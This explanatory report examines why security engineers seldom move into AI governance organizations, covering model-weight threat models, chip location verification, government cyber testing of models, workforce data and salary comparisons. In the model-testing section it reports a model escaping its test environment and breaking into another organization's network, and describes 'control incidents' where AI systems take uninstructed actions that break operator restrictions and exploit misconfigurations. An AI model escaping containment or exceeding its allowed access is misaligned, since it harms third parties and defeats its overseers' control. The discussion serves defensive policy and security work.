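# Why security engineers rarely move into AI governance organizations

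## What would a security engineer do in an AI governance organization?

AI governance organizations are think tanks, government institutes and nonprofits that design, study or promote rules and agreements for advanced AI. The term excludes companies that build AI, even if they employ policy staff. Many of the proposed rules depend on computer security. A requirement to keep a dangerous model away from criminals does little good if a thief can copy the model, and two countries will hesitate to sign a treaty limiting AI training if neither can check what the other is running.

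Security engineers build, test or attack computer systems professionally to keep others from misusing them. The profession includes cryptographers and hardware security specialists. Within AI, their field is called AI security, which means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse. Few of them work on governance. According to *AI security*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the organizations trying to govern AI often lack sophisticated security knowledge, which hampers both their policy drafting and their technical work.

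### The employers

RAND, a nonprofit research organization with a long record of defense work, is the oldest and largest of the think tanks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is smaller and hires mostly for remote positions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University in Washington.

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and a US body inside the standards agency NIST, test advanced models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) called the US body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its web page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name probably changed because of an executive order. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that President Trump in September told all federal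 departments to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". CAISI still appears in many places, including parts of NIST's site.

Some AI governance organizations are small technical nonprofits. METR, Palisade Research and Redwood Research run experiments on AI models, and the SL5 Task Force writes security requirements for the facilities that hold them. This report does not count frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, as governance organizations. Much of the governance organizations' work is about these labs, which compete with them for the same engineers.

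Many of the nonprofits, including 80,000 Hours, developed with money or staff from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. A security engineer from a bank or a software company may never have heard of the movement.

### Protecting model weights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to process about 750 words with a stolen copy.

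Labs have their own security teams, but a regulator cannot tell from a company's promise of strong security which attackers the company could keep out. Outside advisers help answer that question with a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, how, and why.

To work out how to protect AI model weights, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attacking operations into five classes by resources and skill, with the best-funded state operations at the top. They then listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from password guessing to bribery to military takeover, and worked with the experts to score how feasible each one is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND defined five security levels, one per class of attacker, and assigned defenses to them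 largely by these scores. Each defense goes in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weakest classes, so a lab worried only about those classes can ignore these attacks. In *Security*, a talk on data centers published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker said that level one stops amateurs, level three copes with crime syndicates or insiders, and level five is for the priority target of a nation state.

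An adviser without security experience is likely to misjudge what attackers can do. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know about certain offensive tools or assumed they were infeasible. One example is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts mostly agreed about everyday digital break-ins but disagreed about the methods of well-funded states, such as reading secrets from the signals that equipment leaks. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know about never become public, so an analyst who relies on published cases will underestimate how much security is needed.

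*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for RAND's highest security level. Its threat model assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. One requirement is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so it would take about three months to send over a line that carries a million bits a second, and frontier models run to terabytes. But the same limit may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and the draft leaves that question open. Weighing the added security against the constraint on training takes someone who understands both how data leaks from a network and how a lab trains its models.

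A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), applies the same method to the know-how that makes AI systems better. This know-how is harder to protect, since an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation. The report identifies 44 ways to steal it. Its central recommendation is compartmentalization, meaning that few people ever hold a complete insight.

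### Checking what chips are doing

Compute verification means checking how the owners of AI chips use them, so that one party can confirm that another is following a rule or treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical mechanisms that detect violations. Security engineers mostly work on the mechanisms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a treaty that allows its parties to run existing models but forbids large-scale training. Verifying compliance would require a way to tell the two apart from outside.

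Some proposals rely on a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into a chip or its firmware to help enforce or verify a rule. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that report their location and chips that can't connect in groups above a certain size. Many such features have not been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a rating of "low technological readiness" for on-chip mechanisms, with no working prototypes.

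Location checks are further along and are a good example of the work. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but smugglers get around the restrictions. The Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The bill calls for "feasible and appropriate" techniques but doesn't name one, so someone who can judge feasibility has to choose.

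Satellite positioning will not do. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, attackers can fake GPS signals, which in any case often fail to penetrate data center walls. The leading alternative uses time. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal outruns light, so the chip must lie within a distance

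r = ½ρκc

of the server, where ρ is the round-trip time, c the speed of light and κ the fraction of that speed at which signals travel through the network. With κ at two-thirds, a usual figure for glass fiber, a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers. IAPS set out the case for this approach early on, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and engineers have since demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

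A security engineer would begin by asking how the chip's owner might fake its location. The owner could, for example, delay the chip's replies to a server. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a dishonest host can lengthen the delay but never shorten it below the true travel time. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply by itself doesn't show where the chip is. If a policy team put a landmark server inside a forbidden country and treated slow replies as evidence that the chips were elsewhere, any smuggler could pass the test by delaying the replies.

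Another way to cheat is to steal the chip's identity. The proof in each reply depends on a secret key stored on the chip, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract it. An ordinary computer in the permitted country could then answer as if it were the chip. The researchers suggest recognizing each chip by tiny physical differences instead of a key, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. Those tests are weak evidence that the method would stop a determined smuggler with a warehouse of chips. But a bill's drafters could easily miss the risk of a stolen key, since the protocol works as long as everyone is honest.

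### Testing what models can do to other computers

Governments also want to know how well a new model can hack. CAISI's Cyber team measures how far models can find software flaws, build working attacks and automate the rest of an intrusion, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. (None of CAISI's six teams was hiring when NIST last updated that page, on September 30, 2026.) In a typical test, the evaluators put a model in a closed-off network, give it a hacker's tools and see how far it gets. Someone then has to interpret the result, because a score alone may not show whether the model repeated a published attack on old software, discovered a new flaw or found a shortcut to the answer without attacking anything.

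A worse failure is for the model to escape the test. In July 2026 a model under test found unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's live network, which Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the Hugging Face incident. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and has an interest in alarming its readers, but government agencies were also concerned about escapes. In October NIST's CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) described them as the federal government's most detailed guidance yet on securing such test environments.

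Much of the advice would be familiar to any corporate security team. It includes giving the model only the access its task requires, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, using machines once and discarding them, and having a fast way to shut everything down. But NIST, NSA and CISA also define a "control incident", in which the AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's restrictions. The system is then the source of the threat, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident it would be the target. They tell developers to expect that models will frequently find and exploit any misconfiguration. Machine learning researchers might leave an internet connection open for convenience, so that the model can download software.

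### An ordinary week in each job

Job notices and official guidance describe duties rather than how people spend their days, but they are enough to show how much the two jobs differ. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide for NIST, organizes corporate security work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An engineer might review a colleague's design on Monday, fix a vulnerability in a server on Tuesday and spend the rest of the week investigating a suspicious login. The work is for the company's own engineers and managers, who weigh security against other business risks. The engineer has done well if attackers stay out, or if the company notices them quickly and recovers.

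Think tanks mostly produce text. IAPS published two job notices titled *Researchers / Senior Researchers* (2025), one for work on chips and hardware security and the other for a team on AI threats to national security. The duties were nearly identical: long research projects, policy memos, answers to government requests for information, and outreach to agencies and AI companies. Neither notice included running or defending a system. For both roles, IAPS wanted clear writing, particularly for policymakers, and expected senior hires to establish it as "go-to, highly trusted experts" in their area. Government testers and technical nonprofits do work closer to engineering, since they build tests and try to break things, but they also write for officials and labs.

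*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also mixes engineering and policy. It reports what more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society think AI security most needs. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI came first for importance, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights came eighth. The ranking deserves some caution because, as the paper discloses, three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs and governments and could profit from several of the recommendations.

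Policy work succeeds when other people adopt its categories, which takes years. RAND's five security levels are about the best example. The SL5 Task Force built a standard on them, and an essay published by the think tank IFP proposed a national sprint to reach the highest one. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, identified the scale as RAND's. Two and a half years after publication, the scale had become a common measure, and the companies' ratings on it implied that neither could keep out a capable state.

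Most projects get less attention. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that people may make little use of what they build, that managers may not supervise them closely, and that colleagues without a security background sometimes do not notice when their ideas repeat existing work. On a corporate team, another engineer would usually catch the repetition in review.

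## How scarce are security engineers in AI governance?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many security engineers move into AI governance organizations or how many applicants each opening draws. Good data is lacking even for the wider market for AI security jobs. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2, a membership organization for security professionals, launched a coalition to collect such data only in October 2026. The claim that governance organizations lack security engineers therefore rests on one rough head count and on what people who recruit for the field say.

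### One head count

In a post, Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), a large funder of AI safety work, estimated that about 120 people had worked on significantly advancing five neglected areas of AI security with existential risk in mind, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Many worked on this only part-time, and Chaver put the full-time equivalent at 40 to 60. The post was probably written between November 2025 and April 2026, because it uses the funder's new name but does not mention Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed governments that April.

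| Problem | Chaver's estimate of contributors |
|---|---|
| Preventing theft of model weights and algorithms | 30–40 |
| Preventing tampering with models, for example through poisoned training data | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use powerful models, including through hardware-enabled mechanisms | 2–10 |
| Compute verification | 20–30 |
| Getting useful work safely from AI systems that may be untrustworthy | 5–15 |
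| Detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission | 1–5 |

Chaver treats theft and tampering as a single area. The rows add up to between 88 and 150 people, and the total of 120 presumably comes from the midpoint, 119.

Chaver got these numbers by listing the organizations working on each problem and estimating how many people at each one contributed. She called the investigation relatively shallow and thought she had probably missed independent researchers and non-public work. Missing non-public work could matter a good deal for compute verification, since intelligence agencies and chip companies publish little about how they would check a rival's hardware.

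The count of 120 is probably too high for security engineers in governance organizations. It includes staff at frontier labs and startups, and some contributors are likely to be machine learning researchers or policy analysts who have never worked in security. If half of the people working on compute verification had built or attacked hardware for a living, there would be 10 to 15 such specialists across labs, companies, think tanks and universities.

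The total also depends heavily on who counts as a contributor. The SL5 Task Force works with more than 50 participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which is more than the 30 to 40 people Chaver counted working on the whole problem of theft. The participants include chip providers, data center operators and program managers, most of whom presumably keep their usual jobs. A count of people who moved into AI governance would miss an engineer who contributes by reviewing a draft standard one afternoon a month.

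Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports an ISC2 estimate of 5.5 million cybersecurity workers worldwide, so Chaver's 120 would amount to about one in 46,000. But this ratio is weak evidence of a shortage, because most of the 5.5 million could not do the work. Chaver thinks AI governance most needs mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, the largest cloud companies or national security. It also needs people who know AI infrastructure and hardware in depth, and people who can write standards or argue for them. The relevant pool is therefore far smaller than the profession, and nobody has measured it.

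Compute verification also has fewer people working on it than two other AI security problems, which make a fairer comparison. Chaver estimated that 150 to 200 people work on protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks and 120 to 150 on securing code that AI writes. Chaver acknowledges that other fields may be even smaller and just as important, so a low head count alone does not show where the next engineer should go.

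### Seven years of recruiting

In February 2018, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began looking for a full-time security expert to help the organizations it funded. Sixteen months later it still had not found one, as two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum. Senior security professionals had told them that it was a "seller's market".

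Several of their other reasons had more to do with the employer. The job matched no standard title in the profession. The funder knew little about security, which made it hard to attract and judge candidates. It was also cautious about hiring anyone who would learn the weak points of its grantees' systems, and it worried that grantees would feel pressure to work with whomever it hired. A search like that could fail even if qualified engineers were plentiful.

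Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that demand for security experts in work on global catastrophic risks was roughly 3 to 15 people, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years, and that it was at least plausible it would pass 75. Chaver's figure of 40 to 60 full-time equivalents suggests that the field passed 25 before the ten years were up. The comparison is inexact because the forecast concerned jobs for security experts and included biological risks, while Chaver counted contributors of any background.

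To address the shortage, a 2019 post proposed that people already worried about catastrophic risks train as security engineers, perhaps at Google or in a government agency. One reader commented that the post had prompted them to apply for a six-month security rotation at Google. The EA Forum reading list *Information security* includes two more pieces on the subject from 2022. In April 2023, 80,000 Hours added the career to its top recommendations. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* explained that AI labs in particular often described these roles as hard to fill. Many of the organizations 80,000 Hours spoke to wanted people who cared about reducing the risk of catastrophe.

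By 2026 the advice had largely reversed. In its current career review, 80,000 Hours recommends AI security mainly to people who already have security experience, because they can learn what they need about AI faster than an AI specialist can learn security. The review also pays much more attention to governance. It describes a shortage of people in every part of the field, with the worst gaps in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. People who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine learning are rare, even inside frontier labs, and the field has far more junior people than senior ones.

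The review contains no count of vacancies or failed searches. 80,000 Hours talks to many employers and probably knows the field well, but its purpose is to steer people into careers like this one. The reports of a shortage also come from a small circle and aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate surveys. Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours staff before publishing, and the 2026 review refers readers to Coefficient Giving for money to change careers.

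### Demand after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release. Mythos had found exploitable flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, it was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of hacking skill. Governance organizations had to respond quickly. IAPS published a policy memo on Mythos on April 16, nine days after Anthropic described the model (cited in ARI 2026, from an advocacy group).

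So these organizations had more security questions to answer because of Mythos. It is harder to establish whether they also created more jobs. The 80,000 Hours review opens with Mythos but doesn't compare hiring before and after it.

In the wider US job market, employers advertised 235,786 cybersecurity jobs from January through September 2026, according to data from the staffing firm CyberSN reported in *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026). That was 26% fewer than in the same months of 2025, an unusually strong year, but only about 4% fewer than in 2024. Advertisements for AI security engineers more than tripled over the year, to about 2,400, while those for penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the flaws, fell by nearly half.

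Advertisements for testers fell much faster than the market as a whole, and the new models are good at finding flaws, but this doesn't show that AI has begun to replace testers. CyberSN counted advertisements, not how many people employers hired or why they advertised less, and its count starts three months before Mythos. The rise in AI security jobs is also smaller than it sounds, because 2,400 is about 1% of all the advertisements.

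In May, ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who used AI in their jobs. Sixty-two percent did not believe that AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, while 26% did. Sixty-three percent had spent more time reviewing AI output over the past year, and 89% said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organizations. However, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, though nearly as many thought it was creating new ones. Because respondents make a living from security skills, they have reason to believe that employers will keep needing them.

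Job advertisements show a similar tilt toward experience. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) covers an AI Workforce Consortium report on the G7 economies, in which roles with senior titles grew by 65% and junior roles by 5.9%. The share of advertisements listing AI skills doubled in a year, to 28.5%. This growth is hard to reconcile with the decline CyberSN reported, even allowing for the different countries. Factors other than AI also drive demand for specialists. SANS, which sells security training, reported that demand for new specialist roles rose from 23% to 53% in a year and linked the rise to regulations such as NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

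If the tilt is real, it makes hiring more difficult for governance organizations. They want experienced engineers who understand AI, and other employers seem to be competing harder for the same people. A surplus of junior applicants or unemployed penetration testers would do little to help fill a post in chip security.

### Too few people, too few posts or poor matching

Governance organizations could be short of security engineers because few people can do the work, few employers have funded posts for them, or the two sides do not find each other. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier used the same division in *Cybersecurity for the Public Interest* (2019) to explain why so few technologists worked on public policy. He saw problems with all three but thought the biggest was a lack of demand, because not enough organizations understood that they needed technologists.

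Schneier's model was public-interest law, which barely existed in the 1960s. The Ford Foundation and others built it by paying for legal aid clinics at universities and fellowships at organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union. By 2019, Schneier wrote, the ACLU could advertise a staff attorney job at a third to a tenth of normal pay and get hundreds of applicants. A fifth of Harvard Law School's graduates went into public-interest law, while the share of computer science graduates doing comparable work was "basically zero". On this account, the willing applicants came after the funded jobs, so funders would need to pay for jobs before expecting many applicants.

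Demand in AI governance is uneven. Chaver judged that policy research organizations such as RAND and IAPS were mature enough to take on more people. Outside the labs, however, she found few organizations that could turn their proposals into working technology, and for many proposals she found none. An engineer who wants to build compute verification devices rather than write memos about them may find no employer. Chaver also listed founders and leaders among the people the field most lacks, and organizations that would build this technology can't hire engineers until someone starts them. Government demand is also unclear. CAISI has declared a "severe shortage" of candidates, yet it was not hiring in September.

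Security engineers were poorly matched with policy jobs in 2019. In a comment on Schneier's essay, a system administrator from the Washington area described hearing policymakers make ridiculous statements about encryption, and asked what qualifications a technical person needed to get involved. Such a person now has more sources of help. 80,000 Hours lists AI security openings on its job board, and the organization Heron advises security professionals on AI security careers. Both are most useful to engineers who already know that AI governance exists and want to work in it.

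Employers who say that hiring is hard may not be facing a shortage of qualified people. They may pay too little, or write job descriptions that candidates don't recognize. CSET examined a similar complaint about AI workers during the Biden administration. Companies had repeatedly named hiring in surveys as the biggest barrier to adopting AI, but CSET found little evidence of a massive skills gap. Any shortage was probably confined to a few highly specialized roles, such as research scientists, and the supply of software developers and data scientists was responding to demand.

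Cybersecurity can evidently need more workers while some of its members are unemployed. For years ISC2 published a global workforce gap, which reached 4.8 million in 2024. It calculated the gap by subtracting the number of professionals at work from the number that survey participants said their organizations required. No one had the money to hire many of those missing workers. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) dropped the estimate, on the grounds that participants now considered skills a more pressing need than headcount. Of its 16,029 participants, 30% attributed skills shortages to not finding people with the right skills and 29% to not having the budget to hire enough of them. In the same year, 39% reported hiring freezes and 24% reported layoffs on security teams.

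CSET's exception for specialized roles fits part of AI governance. The economist David Autor, whose remarks accompanied CSET's findings, contrasted most AI skills with surgery and nuclear engineering, where training takes five to ten years. Hardware security against a hostile state looks more like surgery, because engineers learn it through years of attacking real devices, often in classified work. The supply of people for these jobs is probably limited, since more funding this year will not produce many more such engineers next year.

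The claim that security engineers are scarce is less convincing for more general work, such as judging whether a lab's security plan would keep out a criminal gang, which many experienced corporate engineers could do. Employers may create some of the scarcity in this kind of work by looking for several uncommon qualifications in one person. Chaver wrote that policy research organizations need people with a strong technical security background, policy skills and a grasp of global catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, thinks that for most roles an engineer can learn about AI on the job.

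Better hiring records from employers would help show whether the problem is a lack of qualified people or low salaries. If a think tank advertised a hardware security post at the market rate and still had no qualified applicant after six months, that would be good evidence of a lack of people. If the post filled quickly once the salary rose, the problem was the salary. No AI governance organization appears to have published such records, though each has them for its own searches.

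## How much pay would a security engineer give up?

Advertised salaries suggest that the size of the pay cut depends mainly on where the engineer works now. A senior security engineer at a frontier lab would lose more than half of their base salary by joining CAISI, the US government's testing body. An engineer in an ordinary corporate job could often join a think tank without a pay cut. Advertised salaries are the best evidence on pay because employers do not publish their hiring records.

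### Posted pay in 2026

Anthropic is at the top of the comparison. Its *Senior Software Security Engineer* covers posts in San Francisco, New York and Seattle, with equity on top of the base salary. In September, Anthropic (2026) still listed the same salary range, for people with at least five years of experience. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) is for engineers with at least eight years of experience, and the work would include designing the systems that protect model weights.

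The nearest government equivalent was a job on CAISI's Agent Security team, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents or poison their training data. The job listing, NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026), was open to applicants for three weeks in February.

RAND advertised two fixed-term residencies at its center for AI and security. An engineer would apply for *AI Security Resident* (2026), where the work could include building threat models or tools for testing how well AI can hack. Few engineers would qualify for *AI Policy Resident*, which calls for a degree in public policy, economics, law or a similar field. Despite the title of IAPS's *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, IAPS wanted generalists in AI governance and valued fluency in that field above specific domain experience.

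For ordinary security jobs, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives the wages that US employers paid in May 2025.

| Post | Annual pay | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff-level security engineer | $405,000–$485,000 | $445,000 |
| Anthropic, senior security engineer | $320,000–$405,000 | $362,500 |
| RAND, AI security resident | $118,500–$261,400 | $189,950 |
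| NIST, CAISI Agent Security team | $121,785–$197,200 | about $159,500 |
| RAND, AI policy resident | $110,900–$183,300 | $147,100 |
| IAPS, frontier security researcher | $71,000–$200,000 | $135,500 |
| All US information security analysts (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | $75,090–$199,850 (middle 80%) | $129,180 (median) |

These figures are rough. A posted range is what an employer is prepared to offer, and most hires may be paid near one end of it. The numbers for CAISI and RAND come from job boards that copied the notices. RAND's range for the security residency also includes a supplement that staff receive when they take vacation. Some rows mix levels of seniority, since CAISI's range covers two grades and IAPS's covers two job titles.

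CAISI staff work in person in Washington or San Francisco, while IAPS hires remotely in most countries and pays 10% more to people in those two cities. A salary of $150,000 buys much more in Pittsburgh, where RAND was also hiring, than in San Francisco.

### The loss at the midpoint

A senior engineer who leaves a $362,500 job at Anthropic for one at CAISI that pays about $159,500 loses about $203,000 a year, or about 56% of base pay. Two years in government would cost that engineer about $406,000 before tax. The loss in take-home pay would be somewhat smaller, because higher salaries are taxed at higher rates.

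The gap remains even when the ends of the pay ranges are compared instead of the midpoints. An engineer who moved from the bottom of Anthropic's range at this level to the top of CAISI's would still lose 38% of their pay. At staff level, the smallest possible loss is 51%.

CAISI has little room to offer more. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, reports that the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. Bonuses could lift the total to $250,600 at most, still $69,400 below the bottom of Anthropic's senior range. NIST runs its own pay system, but the top of CAISI's range is only 1% above the $195,200 limit, so a similar ceiling presumably applies.

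RAND can pay more. Its security residency has three tiers, and the expert tier pays $167,300 to $261,400. At the midpoint of that range, the Anthropic engineer would take a 41% pay cut.

By contrast, an engineer who now earns $147,000, somewhat above the national median, would lose little or no pay by moving to RAND. The policy residency, the lower-paid of RAND's two posts, has a salary midpoint of almost exactly that amount. In the security residency, RAND would choose the pay tier by education and experience. The midpoint is $145,200 for the lowest tier and $179,050 for the middle one, so the engineer would roughly break even or gain about $32,000.

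At IAPS, an engineer's pay would depend on job title. Senior researchers earn $101,000 to $200,000 and researchers $71,000 to $100,000, and IAPS sets the exact figure by "prior relevant experience" and location. An engineer with ten years in security but no policy publications might be hired as a researcher. For someone earning $147,000, that would be a pay cut of at least 32%.

The official median probably understates what the most suitable engineers earn, because it covers people who maintain firewalls and monitor networks as well as people who could take apart a chip. The best-paid tenth of security analysts earn more than $199,850, which is higher than any salary CAISI offered. Those analysts would take a pay cut in government, though often a much smaller one than an engineer from a lab would.

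In Britain the pay gap between lab and government is a little wider. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, from July 2026, lists £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. In London, Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* listed £240,000 to £325,000 in January, and by September its *Software Security Engineer* listed £255,000 to £325,000. Moving from the midpoint of Anthropic's September range, £290,000, to the midpoint of the institute's, £105,000, would mean a 64% pay cut.

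A generous government pension makes up some of the lost pay. The AI Security Institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, but it pays a large part of each salary as a "technical allowance", which doesn't count toward the pension. On its highest salary of £145,000, only £74,605 is base salary, so the contribution is about £21,600.

British engineers in other public-interest jobs could earn more by moving to the AI Security Institute. In June the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for an offensive security engineer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The lowest salary at the AI Security Institute is 26% above the top of that range.

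The pay gap can therefore help explain why security engineers at frontier labs rarely move to AI governance organizations. It is a poor explanation for the much larger number at banks, hospitals and ordinary software companies, since many of them would lose little or no pay.

The idea that security engineers would have to take a pay cut also does not fit government hackers well. RAND prefers applicants who have completed programs such as the Computer Network Operations Development Program, which trains people for offensive work in government. Federal pay limits apply to most who stay in such jobs, so a RAND residency could be a raise for them, though a defense contractor may offer a bigger one.

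The engineers who would lose the most pay are also among those Chaver thinks AI governance needs most, so a pay gap that affects a small part of the profession could explain a larger part of the shortage. But the gap only measures how much pay engineers would lose, and nobody appears to have surveyed them about why they stay in their current jobs.

### Shares, contracts and conflicts of interest

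Base salary leaves out shares, which can be a large part of pay at a technology company. Companies usually grant shares in installments over several years, and an employee who leaves forfeits any that have not yet vested, or become theirs. If a company grants an engineer $400,000 in shares in equal installments over four years, leaving after one year costs $300,000, or more if the share price has risen. Many companies also make new grants before the old ones run out, so leaving may be expensive at any time.

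Anthropic promises equity in its notices without giving an amount, so the full loss for its engineers is more than 56%. Salvador and colleagues put median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at over $500,000. That figure comes from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, and presumably includes shares. A security engineer earning that much would take a 68% pay cut by moving to CAISI at the midpoint.

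Hardware security specialists may have just as much money to lose, because some work for chip companies whose shares have risen sharply. Salvador and colleagues cite a report that more than 80% of Nvidia's staff have become millionaires. Hardware security specialists could also best judge whether a chip can reliably report its location.

Joining the government can also affect shares that an engineer already owns. New staff on the Agent Security team had to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and again every year, according to NIST. The form doesn't require them to sell anything, but ethics officials use it to find conflicts of interest. Federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect their own finances. An engineer who kept shares in Anthropic probably couldn't test Anthropic's models, and little of the job would remain without such work. Salvador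 and colleagues say that experts hesitate to join the government because they would have to sell most of their equity in private technology companies.

Someone who expects those shares to keep rising may mind having to sell them more than taking a lower salary. The federal rules do not cover the staff of private think tanks, so an engineer who joined RAND or IAPS could keep vested shares unless the employer had a similar policy.

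CAISI's terms also make the job less secure. NIST can extend the appointment up to four years without another competition, but it may first require a one-year trial period. The job ends after that year unless officials certify in writing that keeping the engineer advances the public interest. They may consider the agency's needs and interests as well as the engineer's performance, so someone who did good work could still lose the job if priorities changed. Applicants also had to pass a drug test, and NIST employs only US citizens at the center.

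An engineer with a secure job might reasonably worry about the center's future. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Think tanks also offer temporary posts. IAPS advertised a one-year contract that could become permanent, though it would negotiate permanent employment from the start for exceptional candidates. RAND's notice for its renewable security residency lists the term as two years in one place and three years in another.

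A gap between jobs can erase a modest raise. The midpoint for a senior researcher at IAPS is $150,500, about 17% above the median for US security analysts. If the contract ended after a year and the engineer then spent three months looking for work, their pay would average $120,400 a year over those 15 months, 7% below the median. Corporate employees get laid off too, as ISC2's 2025 survey shows, but an engineer on a fixed-term contract knows in advance when their pay may stop, which matters to anyone with a mortgage or a family.

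### Do low salaries keep people away?

80,000 Hours writes in its career review that, surprisingly, even nonprofits and small companies can offer salaries on par with other security roles, while government roles pay less and frontier companies "pay a lot". The review gives no figures, but the posted ranges mostly support it. Pay for RAND's security residency and the senior title at IAPS compares well with ordinary security pay, but pay for the junior title at IAPS does not. Even the midpoint of CAISI's range is 23% above the median for security analysts, so government pays less only in comparison with better-paid security jobs.

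Two think tanks are a small sample, and equal pay doesn't help an engineer who isn't qualified for the job. RAND requires experience managing technical teams and project budgets. IAPS looks for people who can reason about catastrophic risks from AI and turn their analysis into policy. An engineer earning $147,000 may have no experience with either kind of work.

Low federal pay has not stopped technologists from showing interest in government. In December 2025 the US government announced the Tech Force, which places cohorts of 1,000 technical fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Salvador and colleagues. This is weak evidence about experienced security engineers, since expressing interest is not a commitment and many of those people may have been early in their careers. But it does suggest that many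 people with technical skills would accept a federal salary.

Public-interest law makes it harder to argue that pay explains the shortage, because Schneier reported hundreds of applicants for ACLU posts at a third to a tenth of normal pay. AI governance organizations mostly require a smaller pay cut. The midpoint of CAISI's salary range is 44% of the midpoint for a senior engineer at Anthropic, and the midpoint of RAND's expert tier is 59%. If the Anthropic engineer earns $500,000 including shares, CAISI still offers about a third of that. Only the junior title at IAPS, at 24%, falls well inside the range that lawyers apparently accept.

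Schneier gave no source for these figures, and the number of applicants is a poor measure of how many could do the work. The ACLU can hire from a very large profession, while a think tank that needs a chip security specialist has few candidates. Even so, if a large pay cut were enough to put people off, public-interest law organizations would have trouble filling their posts too.

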